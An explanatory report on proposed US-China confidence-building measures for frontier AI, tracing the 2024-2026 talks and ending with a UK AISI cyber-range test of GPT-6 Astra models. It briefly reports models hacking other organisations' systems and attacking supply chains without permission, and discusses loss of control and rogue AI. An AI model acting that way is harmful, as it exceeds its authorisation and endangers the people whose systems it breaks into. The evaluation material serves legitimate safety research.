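# Five measures for international talks on frontier AI: capability testing, release notification, model security, incident reporting and crisis communication

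## The proposals and the state of the talks

Frontier models are general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Companies in the United States and China build most of them, and the two governments compete for the lead. Officials, researchers and companies have looked for practical steps that rival states could take without first negotiating a treaty. Five proposals recur: testing models for dangerous capabilities, giving notice before a release, protecting models against theft, reporting incidents, and keeping a line of communication open for crises. In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping took up part of this list by agreeing on a government dialogue about AI and a channel for AI incidents. By early December, neither government had published rules for the dialogue or the channel.

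### Models, weights and harm across borders

A developer trains a model by running a very large amount of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers and gradually changing the numbers to improve the output. The final numbers are called the model's weights. Producing them can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but they are stored in computer files that can be copied like any others. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware and train it further, for instance so that it no longer refuses the requests its developer trained it to refuse.

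Most American frontier developers keep their models' weights on servers they control and sell access, which lets them watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw a model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by posting the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Several leading Chinese developers release models this way, so the two countries' industries, as well as their governments, are divided over who may hold the weights.

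Governments worry most about dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause mass harm if someone misused them or if they ran out of control, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping to make a biological weapon. Neither kind of harm would be confined to the country where the model was built. Hospitals in Ohio and Hunan run much of the same software, so a criminal who uses an American or Chinese model to find a flaw in it can attack both.

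Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing made this argument just before the leaders' summit of May 2026. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article that collected Chinese views of the summit, she pointed to the spread of cyber and biosecurity attack capabilities to non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. She also warned that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. For example, an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, might break into a foreign network while pursuing an ordinary goal. The victim would see an intrusion from a rival's territory and have to guess the intention behind it.

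In an essay that the same article describes, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and well-connected Beijing think tank, went further and warned that loss of control over AI could set off nuclear, biological and financial crises. It cited Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as evidence of how fast capabilities were advancing.

### Five measures, and what kind of measure they are

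Capability testing means that governments run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and share the methods or results. Release notification means that one government tells another that a model is about to become available, without asking permission. Model security means protecting a model's weights from theft by a foreign intelligence service, a criminal group or an employee. Incident reporting means telling others when an AI system has caused serious harm or a serious breach of security or control, and perhaps also reporting near misses. Crisis communication is a standing channel that lets governments reach each other quickly while an event is unfolding and its cause is uncertain.

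Most of these are what diplomats call confidence-building measures, limited and often voluntary steps that reduce the chance of rivals misreading each other without limiting what either may build. The standard examples come from the Cold War. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, thirty-five states from both blocs and the neutral countries agreed voluntarily to give at least 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. Other states had no right to forbid a manoeuvre. By contrast, the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles was an arms-control limit. Each side had to destroy a whole class of missiles, and each sent inspectors to check that the other had done so.

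When an agreement limits what states may do, a side that cheats gains an advantage over the side that complies, so both want strong verification, meaning a way to check that the other's declarations are true. A late or incomplete notice also does damage, but it rarely shifts the balance of power, so states can begin a notification agreement with much less checking. Notification also gives them less, since a government may still hold a dangerous manoeuvre after announcing it.

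A measure can move from one family to the other. If a government has to wait for its rival's consent after giving notice of a release, the rival has a veto. Testing also moves to the other family once both sides promise to hold back any model that reaches a threshold, an agreed level of computing power, capability or harm at which a duty begins. So far the two governments have not publicly discussed anything of that kind, and most of the Chinese scholars who wrote about the May summit did not ask for it.

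Their proposals only partly overlap with the five measures. Xiao suggested technical exchanges on safety evaluation, scenario exercises (joint or in parallel), talks on terminology, and mechanisms for communicating about incidents. She thought a sweeping framework was unrealistic. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed exchanges on evaluation methods, incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning, provided they were mutual and the United States did not write the rules alone. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's, started with nuclear weapons and wanted Britain, France and Russia to join an existing American-Chinese understanding on human control of them. He also wanted agreed "red lines", which come closer to a limit.

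As the newsletter summarised them, none of the three proposed release notification or common rules for protecting weights. Cai warned against using AI security as a general justification for restricting open-source models. These were scholars' opinions, not government policy, but they suggest that testing and incident reporting would be easier to discuss in Beijing than release notification and weight protection.

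### From Geneva to New York

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. No joint statement followed. That November, Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter credits the Geneva dialogue with this result. If that is right, it is the only substantive agreement the first round of talks led to, and it concerns the use of AI in nuclear command, not the frontier models that companies sell to the public. Formal discussion of AI risks then stopped for two years.

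The United States and China agreed to resume talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. The Chinese government's announcement is four lines long. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun described "constructive exchanges" between the leaders and an agreement to hold a dialogue between the two governments, but did not specify its subjects or participants. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, counted future talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the visit, and said that their aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Of the five measures, model security is the closest to that aim. The aim is also hard to reconcile with open-weight release, which deliberately gives non-state actors access to a model.

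Bessent thought that talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to start. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the two sides were planning their first dialogue on AI under the Trump administration, ahead of Xi's visit to Washington. On 16 September, a few days before that meeting, Bessent said he was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*).

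Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese Vice-Premier, He Lifeng, in New York over the weekend of 19–20 September as part of trade negotiations. Afterwards Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*). He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". His proposal was for incident reporting, and he did not mention notification of new models.

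Xinhua's account of the same weekend, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), reported "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges on trade and mentioned AI in only one sentence, which said the teams had also talked about it. As of that Sunday, the mechanism was an American proposal that the Chinese side had not publicly accepted, though a consultant whom Sedensky quoted was already calling it an initial outcome and a precedent for other countries.

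Chinese and foreign observers number the rounds differently. *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026), from Chinese state radio's 总台环球资讯广播, called the New York talks the first dialogue on AI, held under the trade consultation mechanism. A Fudan University commentary from the time of the May summit treated the Biden-era talks as the first round and described them as an exchange about diplomacy and science. The commentary predicted that the new round would lean towards trade matters such as export controls, because the trade teams were already handling AI and met more often than anyone else. The Geneva and New York talks are probably best understood as separate starts, with different participants and purposes.

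### The September texts

Xi paid a state visit to the United States on 23–25 September and held talks with Trump at the White House on the 24th. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", and proposed that they continue their dialogue on AI, work together to prevent its misuse, and keep it under human control.

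The governments then published separate lists of results. The White House released its list late on Friday 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese list followed on Saturday in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com printed the two AI passages together in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The passages match almost clause for clause, but a few of the small differences between them matter.

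| Point | The White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | Agree to establish one "for AI incidents" |

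"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for advanced AI. In the research literature, the word usually means a system that exceeds human ability across the board, but the administration's usage does not imply this. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that the White House reported both sides had agreed to adopt the term. The eight Chinese points do not mention this agreement, and Chinese officials kept saying "AI". For a channel for incidents to work, both governments need to agree on what counts as an incident, and they began with different words for the technology itself, though the disagreement may be only about a name.

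The lists also differ in the items around the AI passage. In the Chinese list, the passage is seventh of eight points, after counter-narcotics and before the loan of two giant pandas to the zoo in Atlanta. The list omits North Korea, though Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), a report on the White House announcement, covers it as a subject of the summit. Below the eight points, Xinhua added that the two militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This is a separate undertaking, and the Chinese text does not connect it with the AI channel.

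On a strict reading, the September passages commit the governments only to holding another exchange about risks and benefits and setting up a bilateral channel for incidents. Both governments wrote of agreeing to establish the channel, so it did not yet exist. Neither passage defines an incident, requires incidents to be reported, names an office to answer at either end or gives a date for opening the channel. Berkowitz observed at the time that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. The passages do not mention testing, release notification or the protection of weights.

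Officials described a somewhat wider understanding in their remarks. Bessent reported agreement that humans would stay involved in major military decisions, which would extend the 2024 nuclear understanding if the governments put it in writing. Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails" but said they had not been defined. Neither idea appears in the AI passage of either list, so the only evidence for them so far is these remarks.

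### The speech in New York and the meeting in Shenzhen

Beijing kept up a friendly tone through the autumn. At the end of September, a spokesperson said China was willing to continue exchanges through the dialogue, according to the headline of Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). On 23 October, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke of discussing "globally applicable rules and standards" with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). That goal is much more ambitious than an incident channel. Wang made the remark outside any negotiation, to two American visitors, the financier John Thornton and the columnist Thomas Friedman.

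Bessent gave the fullest American statement on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. His prepared remarks, which Reuters covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), added testing to the public agenda. He said the two sides "expect to exchange best practices" on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. He repeated that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, and said one purpose of the dialogue was to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", which is close to a textbook description of confidence-building.

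Bessent described the channel as agreed, but said only that he expected an exchange of best practices on testing. Such an exchange would be a modest form of cooperation, because two laboratories can compare how they test without showing each other a model or a result. In the same speech, he cautioned that American and Chinese interests would not always coincide. Reuters reported that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

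Bessent had said that the leaders' next meeting would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI from Xi. He called for stronger "communication and coordination" to guard against AI's security risks and for AI to always remain under human control. The article also reports that Trump, keeping to his own term, listed super intelligence alongside farm products and energy as an area for more cooperation.

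Xi and Trump agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, not one specific to AI. Xinhua's report contains no rules for the incident channel and no announcement that it had opened. It also contains no account of a session of the AI dialogue, although both September texts had set one for November at the latest. It is unclear from the report whether the leaders' own conversation was meant to count as that session. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent had expected nine days earlier is not mentioned either.

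Reuters reported in November that Trump and Xi would probably meet in December, for the fourth time in 2026, at the G20 summit that the United States was to host in Miami. In September each side had promised to support the other's summit, and both leaders had said they intended to attend. The Chinese list does not mention any AI business in connection with that promise.

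## What makes a measure suitable for talks between rivals

The case for a narrow agenda rests on four premises. Some of the harms that frontier AI could cause would fall on both the United States and China. Some measures would reduce those harms even if neither government trusts the other. Those measures would reveal little of military or commercial value. A government would notice if the other broke its word, or would lose little by not noticing. Anyone who accepts all four should want talks on such measures without waiting for relations to improve. Each premise is true of some measures and false of others, so the premises can also be used to decide what belongs on the agenda.

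### Harms that both countries would suffer

The spread of dangerous capabilities to criminals and terrorists threatens both countries, and uneven rules make the danger worse. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called this problem "safety arbitrage" in Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview published just before the May summit. If American models refuse a dangerous request and a Chinese model does not, an attacker will use the Chinese one and avoid the American safeguards.

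Even a leading critic of Beijing's motives accepts that the United States and China share an interest in preventing catastrophic misuse of AI. McGuire, who ran US policy towards China on AI in Biden's National Security Council, wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that a biological weapon made with AI could be catastrophic for both countries, and that dealing with such risks would eventually take cooperation. But he thinks Beijing worries much more about falling further behind the United States than about what terrorists might do with a model.

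*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for common ground in documents each side had written for its own audience. In April 2024 the researchers collected 44 documents from governments, companies and legal scholars, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. They read each document line by line in its original language and sorted 430 passages by the risk or the type of governance discussed. Two of the researchers then graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

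They found at least moderate overlap on every risk except privacy. Overlap was strong only on unreliable systems and on giving users too little information about how systems work. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities and on weak cybersecurity, a category that includes the theft of model weights. Among types of governance, overlap was also moderate on evaluations and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). It was weak on disclosing information about AI systems to outsiders, which is discouraging for release notification and incident reporting, since both consist of disclosure.

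The study is now a dated guide to American policy, because 161 of its 189 American passages came from executive-branch documents, the most important of which was a Biden order that Trump has since rescinded. Its account of differences in meaning is less dated. In the American documents, the test was whether a model would make it easier to build a chemical weapon than the internet already does. A Chinese state think tank also tested models for hazardous chemicals, but under "content security", a heading that also covered gambling and pornography. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to discuss a forbidden subject and still fail the American one.

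That gap seems to be narrowing. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, pointed to a new report on frontier AI from a committee affiliated with China's internet regulator. The report describes the risks in terms familiar from Western work. Officials can now discuss the same dangers in roughly the same words, though they may still rank them differently.

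### Cooperation without trust

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authority. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give two reasons why this was possible. Both governments would benefit if accidents became less likely, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. The United States did not have to trust Soviet intentions to benefit from a safer Soviet arsenal.

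MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, similarly want the AI dialogue to be an exchange of practice, with no negotiation. Technical experts from each government would describe how they find, assess and reduce three risks: cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and reliability failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would adopt a test or safeguard on condition that the other did the same. Their model is the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. By their account, each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in control of the decision to use those weapons, and the two negotiated only when and how to say so.

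An exchange like this needs very little trust because neither government promises anything. For the same reason, it can only produce what each government was already willing to do, plus whatever each learns from the other. That may be enough for testing, where a laboratory can copy a good method on its own, but not for release notification or incident reporting, which are useless unless the notices arrive. MacCarthy and Schonander come close to admitting this when they suggest adding a commitment to make contact about urgent matters outside the scheduled meetings.

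The record of earlier American-Chinese arrangements is poor. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalled that Beijing suspended military, law-enforcement and climate talks after the US House Speaker visited Taiwan in 2022, and that a military crisis line went unanswered in 2023. He also polled 13 people he knew or had been referred to. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China, and six were involved in AI safety or in "track II" talks, which are unofficial meetings of experts. They rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 for value and for the chance of real progress.

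Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The former officials gave better than even odds to only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The track II group was more hopeful about nearly everything. When Kimmel combined value and feasibility, the leading topics were nuclear risk, chemical and biological threats, controls on what models can do in biology, and dangers from non-state actors. The poll covered only 13 acquaintances, all answering from the American side or from track II circles, so its exact odds are unreliable. But the more pessimistic group was the one with experience of government talks with China, and the suspensions of 2022 show how an unrelated quarrel can halt such talks. A measure can start without trust, but it lasts only if the two governments keep talking.

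### What talks would give away

Intelligence officials on each side will want to know what the other side could learn from the talks. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, separates two kinds of leakage. One is proliferation, which means spreading information about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities. Dual-use capabilities have both harmful and beneficial applications. The brief's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This makes the model easier to steer, and therefore safer, but also more useful, including to an army.

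Unintended capabilities disclosure means revealing, against a government's wishes, how strong its AI already is. It can happen even if nobody gives away a technical secret. For example, if an American engineer mentions that her company has begun testing its models for a particular biological danger, her Chinese counterparts may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the models are now capable enough to pose that danger. Rivals who know that a country is strong in cyber defence can spend more on attack, or look for ways to compete that avoid computer networks.

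It is less clear whether such disclosure also speeds up the race. Guest and Williams cite two mathematical models of technology races. In the older one, the race becomes more dangerous when rivals know more about each other's progress. In the newer one, this happens only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Guest and Williams also exclude anything a government chooses to reveal. This matters for incident reporting, because a useful report of what a model did will usually reveal some of its capabilities. Governments would have to decide in advance that they were willing to accept that.

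RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation, distinguishes between technical and non-technical engagement. Technical safety work can also help developers build more capable or efficient models. For example, developers can improve a model's hacking skill by training it on an evaluation meant to measure that skill. Research into the inner workings of models has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which help developers who are short of advanced chips, as Chinese companies are. RAND prefers non-technical subjects such as risk-management procedures, red lines, the running of a safety institute, and incident reporting. The Americans might even learn from China about incident reporting, since all three Chinese regulations on AI then in force required some form of it.

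RAND admits that this line does not remove every danger. Better "seatbelts and brakes" may encourage a driver to go faster. American officials refused to share locks for nuclear weapons with Pakistan partly because they feared Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness. An army that has learned to manage AI's failures may put AI into more of its weapons. This worry is a reason to start with civilian uses, but not to prefer one measure to another, because it applies to any safety measure that works, including purely procedural ones.

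Bucknall and colleagues asked, for each of four areas of technical work, whether cooperation would advance AI capabilities generally, help the rival in particular, expose other sensitive information, or let the rival do harm, for instance by planting a hidden weakness in shared software. They reasoned from examples rather than measurements and did not weigh the benefits of cooperation. Cooperation seemed easier on verification research and protocols, meaning written procedures and standards, than on shared infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols mostly put into writing what both sides already know, and they include common definitions of an incident and standards for securing model weights.

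Evaluations are an awkward subject for talks between rivals because they involve elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full ability. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This improved results on many tasks, and some developers later built it into their products. A tester who shares techniques like this is also sharing ways to make models better. Yet testing practice is one of the few subjects that Bessent said in November he expected to discuss. Officials could discuss it without giving away these techniques if they exchanged procedures, such as when to test, who does it and what to record, and left out the prompts, the tools and the most sensitive test questions. It is harder to judge how useful the exchange would be without them.

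### When one side cheats

*AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from R Street, an American think tank that favours limited government, uses two treaties to show how countries that comply can lose out to those that do not. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the tonnage of battleships. Japan left the treaty system in 1934 and began to build without limits, after the other signatories had spent years planning their fleets around the caps. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and, while remaining a party, secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street expects AI treaties to invite both withdrawal and secret violation, because a research programme that complies looks the same from outside as one that does not. It concludes that the United States should talk but sign nothing binding.

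Both treaties limited what states could build, and those limits caused the damage. A government that shares its testing procedures and gets nothing in return has not had to stop building anything. The premise about cheating is therefore most likely to hold for exchanges of practice and crisis lines.

Incident reporting is vulnerable to cheating. If one government reports honestly and the other keeps quiet, the silent one collects a record of its rival's failures without revealing its own. It may also learn of a software flaw before everybody has repaired it. The honest side may not find out for years, and in the meantime might take the silence to mean that its rival has had no incidents. Vague wording makes this problem worse. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to steal trade secrets through computer networks "with the intent" of helping their companies. Kimmel writes that neither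 government would accept the other as a judge of intent, and the agreement did not last. A duty to report "serious" incidents would have the same weakness unless the parties defined the term.

### Talks as help for a rival

McGuire bases his objection on the size of the American lead, which he put at eight months in May 2026. He thinks Beijing wants an AI dialogue chiefly to get the technology it needs to close that gap. He points to the complaints about chip controls at Geneva, where China sent diplomats and the United States sent technical experts. He expects no useful agreement while China believes it can catch up, so he thinks the United States should first close every loophole in its export controls and stretch the lead to eighteen months or two years, then negotiate. RAND offers some support, noting that even a few months' advantage could matter if progress speeds up.

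Other sceptics, Kimmel reports, think Beijing gains from long negotiations because they delay changes to a status quo it likes. Each round of talks gives American officials a reason to put off the next restriction, and the talks may end without an agreement.

But a party that wants to stall gains little leverage from an exchange of practice, since neither side is waiting for a concession. The dialogue also did not stop the US from making policy in 2026. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced new licensing rules for advanced chips (ChinaTechNews, *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). McGuire himself does not oppose talks, but he wants them to cover only safety and to take place alongside tighter controls. This is close to what the advocates of a narrow agenda propose.

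Talks also carry information in the other direction. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export-control official at the US embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July that dialogue is how Americans "get visibility" into China's progress and its failures. She added that understanding a rival's vulnerabilities helps anyone who wants to exploit them. This is an effective reply to American hawks, but it is also what a Chinese security official would fear. Chinese participants will say less in the talks the more openly Americans defend them as a source of intelligence.

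### Too little for the danger

Other critics think the narrow agenda is far too modest. The Center for American Progress published *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shortly before the September talks. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that models in internal use had hacked other organisations' systems. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter warning that capabilities might soon advance beyond anyone's ability to control them, and urging governments to "pace" the frontier. The think tank argued that asking laboratories to police themselves was no longer enough, and that the two governments should discuss the speed of development directly. It thought self-interest would be reason enough, since a rogue AI that caused chaos across China would threaten the Communist Party's rule.

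The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, goes much further. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the 10^24 limit. The treaty would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

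They argue that nobody knows how to make such a system share human aims, and that no government should accept even a 10% chance that it would cause human extinction. An incident hotline, they say, does nothing to reduce that risk. If only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so they conclude that the halt has to be international.

The usual objection to a pause is that neither government will agree to one. Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause because China would not. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, and they list lost benefits, the end of the American lead, and leaks of sensitive information through inspections as drawbacks. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. The two governments have not yet defined what counts as an incident, so they are far from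 agreeing to such access. Smaller steps might bring them closer. RAND notes that earlier contact between experts helped the Americans share nuclear locks with the Soviet Union, and that a lack of such contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan.

This rebuts the objection that small measures are pointless, but not the objection that they are too slow. Confidence takes years to build, so if dangerous systems are only a year or two away, a gradual series of technical exchanges will end after the event it was meant to prevent. The two camps disagree mainly about how near and how likely loss of control is, and diplomacy cannot settle that. They still want some of the same first steps. The Center for American Progress also asked for an emergency line, a definition of a "genuine security threat" and a regular working group. Unlike RAND, it wanted both countries to publish their research on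 controlling AI, and argued that this might be worthwhile even if China published nothing, because Chinese models would become safer.

### Whose agenda is it?

The narrow agenda can look to Beijing like a list of American worries. Greer, the US Trade Representative, said in September that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks. Stanciuc (2026) observed in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that these controls are what Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep Chinese access to the best American models off the agenda, although such models may find flaws in software that Chinese hospitals use. China would be helping to manage the risks of a technology while the United States continued to restrict China's supply of it, and would have no chance to raise those restrictions in the talks.

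Chinese writers have made parts of this complaint. Cai Cuihong's first principle for cooperation is reciprocity, and *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes her as saying that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone had defined. She also wants poorer countries to help shape global rules, so that a few technological powers do not control them. Just before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post, summarised by the Center for American Progress, demanding that the parties separate real security threats from mere technological competition and that the United States show that its rules bind its own companies.

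Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, is more even-handed. She faults Washington for proposing to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat. She also writes that Beijing has not publicly said what it wants from the dialogue, which has left the United States to shape many of the proposed items. She asks that no new sanctions or technology restrictions be imposed immediately before a meeting, but she does not ask for export controls to go on the agenda.

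The argument for leaving chips out is that including them would turn an exchange of safety information into a bargain, giving each government a reason to withhold information until it got something in return. Kimmel points out that the two sides already discuss export controls in economic channels. MacCarthy and Schonander try to make the exclusion fair by applying it to American wishes too. They say the United States should not use the talks to press China to give up open-weight models, or to hold back Chinese capabilities by other means. That is a real concession, but the trade is uneven, because the talks would exclude two things China wants, chips and access to models, and only one that some Americans want.

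Events in November showed that an agenda can do little to keep other disputes out of talks. New American rules required licences for advanced chips going to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, and for data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Beijing condemned the rules on 17 November, hours before Trump was due in Shenzhen. Xiao had warned against exactly this timing. The leaders still met. MacCarthy had written on 13 November that technical discussions on AI were scheduled before the summit, but Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions none. Nobody has shown that the chip rules were the reason.

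### Four tests for a proposal

The arguments on all sides suggest four questions to put to any measure before it goes on the agenda.

1. Leakage: could the other side's experts use what they hear to build a stronger system, or to judge their rival's strength better than its government intends? A timetable for testing passes easily. A set of prompts that brings out a model's hacking skill does not.

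2. Reciprocity: would each government accept the same duty for its own companies, and would the duty weigh on them about equally? A rule requiring notice only of open-weight releases would be identical on paper for both countries and would fall mainly on Chinese developers.

3. Checkability: can a government tell from outside whether the other is complying? It knows at once if nobody answers a call. It may never learn of an incident that the other side hid, so a reporting duty needs a clear definition and some independent source of information.

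4. Cost of failure: where does the honest party stand if the other one cheats or leaves? After a failed exchange of testing methods, it has lost some time and a little knowledge. After a failed halt, it may have lost its lead. A crisis line falls in between. It costs almost nothing to set up, but a government that counts on it may make no other arrangements, and will discover the mistake during the crisis.

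## Testing models for dangerous capabilities across borders

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a skilled person could get a model to do something that might cause mass harm. General benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks, such as graduate-level science problems, that developers use mainly to compare models. A high chemistry score suggests that a model knows a good deal of chemistry, but a government cannot tell from that score whether the model could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent.

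Safeguard tests measure how well a developer's protections stop people from misusing a model. Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. The same model can get very different results on the two, as GPT-6 Astra, from the American company OpenAI, did in 2026. It refused 91.5% of the requests that OpenAI designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in September that GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. With its safeguards off, it was also able to break into a well-protected company network without human help.

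Governments worried about foreign models have the most reason to test capabilities, because a model's refusals protect nobody once an attacker has its weights. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first joint guidance from NAAIMES, the international network of government testing institutes, also deals mainly with capabilities and leaves safeguards and propensities for other work.

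### One evaluation from start to finish

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went through all the usual stages, starting with a threat model, a description of who might do harm and how. The threat in this case was a model that breaks into a company's network by itself. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's cyber team tested whether a model could find and exploit a way into a network that experts had reviewed for security and in which nobody had planted a weakness.

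The testers then design a task based on the threat. AISI used to adapt public hacking puzzles, but Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems. It now builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through. The range in this test, Zero Energy, imitates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

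AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards because a refusal would have hidden the ability it wanted to measure. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other conditions that affected how hard the task was. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders. It had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. The models had no internet access or login details, but a setup error gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold.

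Between 10 and 13 November, a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. Constantin gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI thinks more time or different prompts might have changed the result.

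The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but it may still fail sometimes. If its true success rate were 78%, it would have about a 5% chance (0.78¹²) of succeeding twelve times in a row. The result therefore makes a rate much below 78% unlikely, but is quite compatible with 90%. The rate applies only to Zero Energy, since repeated runs on one network cannot show how the model would do on others.

A score needs a threshold to guide a decision. OpenAI rates a model "Critical", its highest level of cyber capability, if the model meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI judged that its results supported a Critical rating for both Astra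 models, chiefly on the second criterion. The wording is open to dispute, however, and another tester could object that a network with nobody watching it is not a hardened target.

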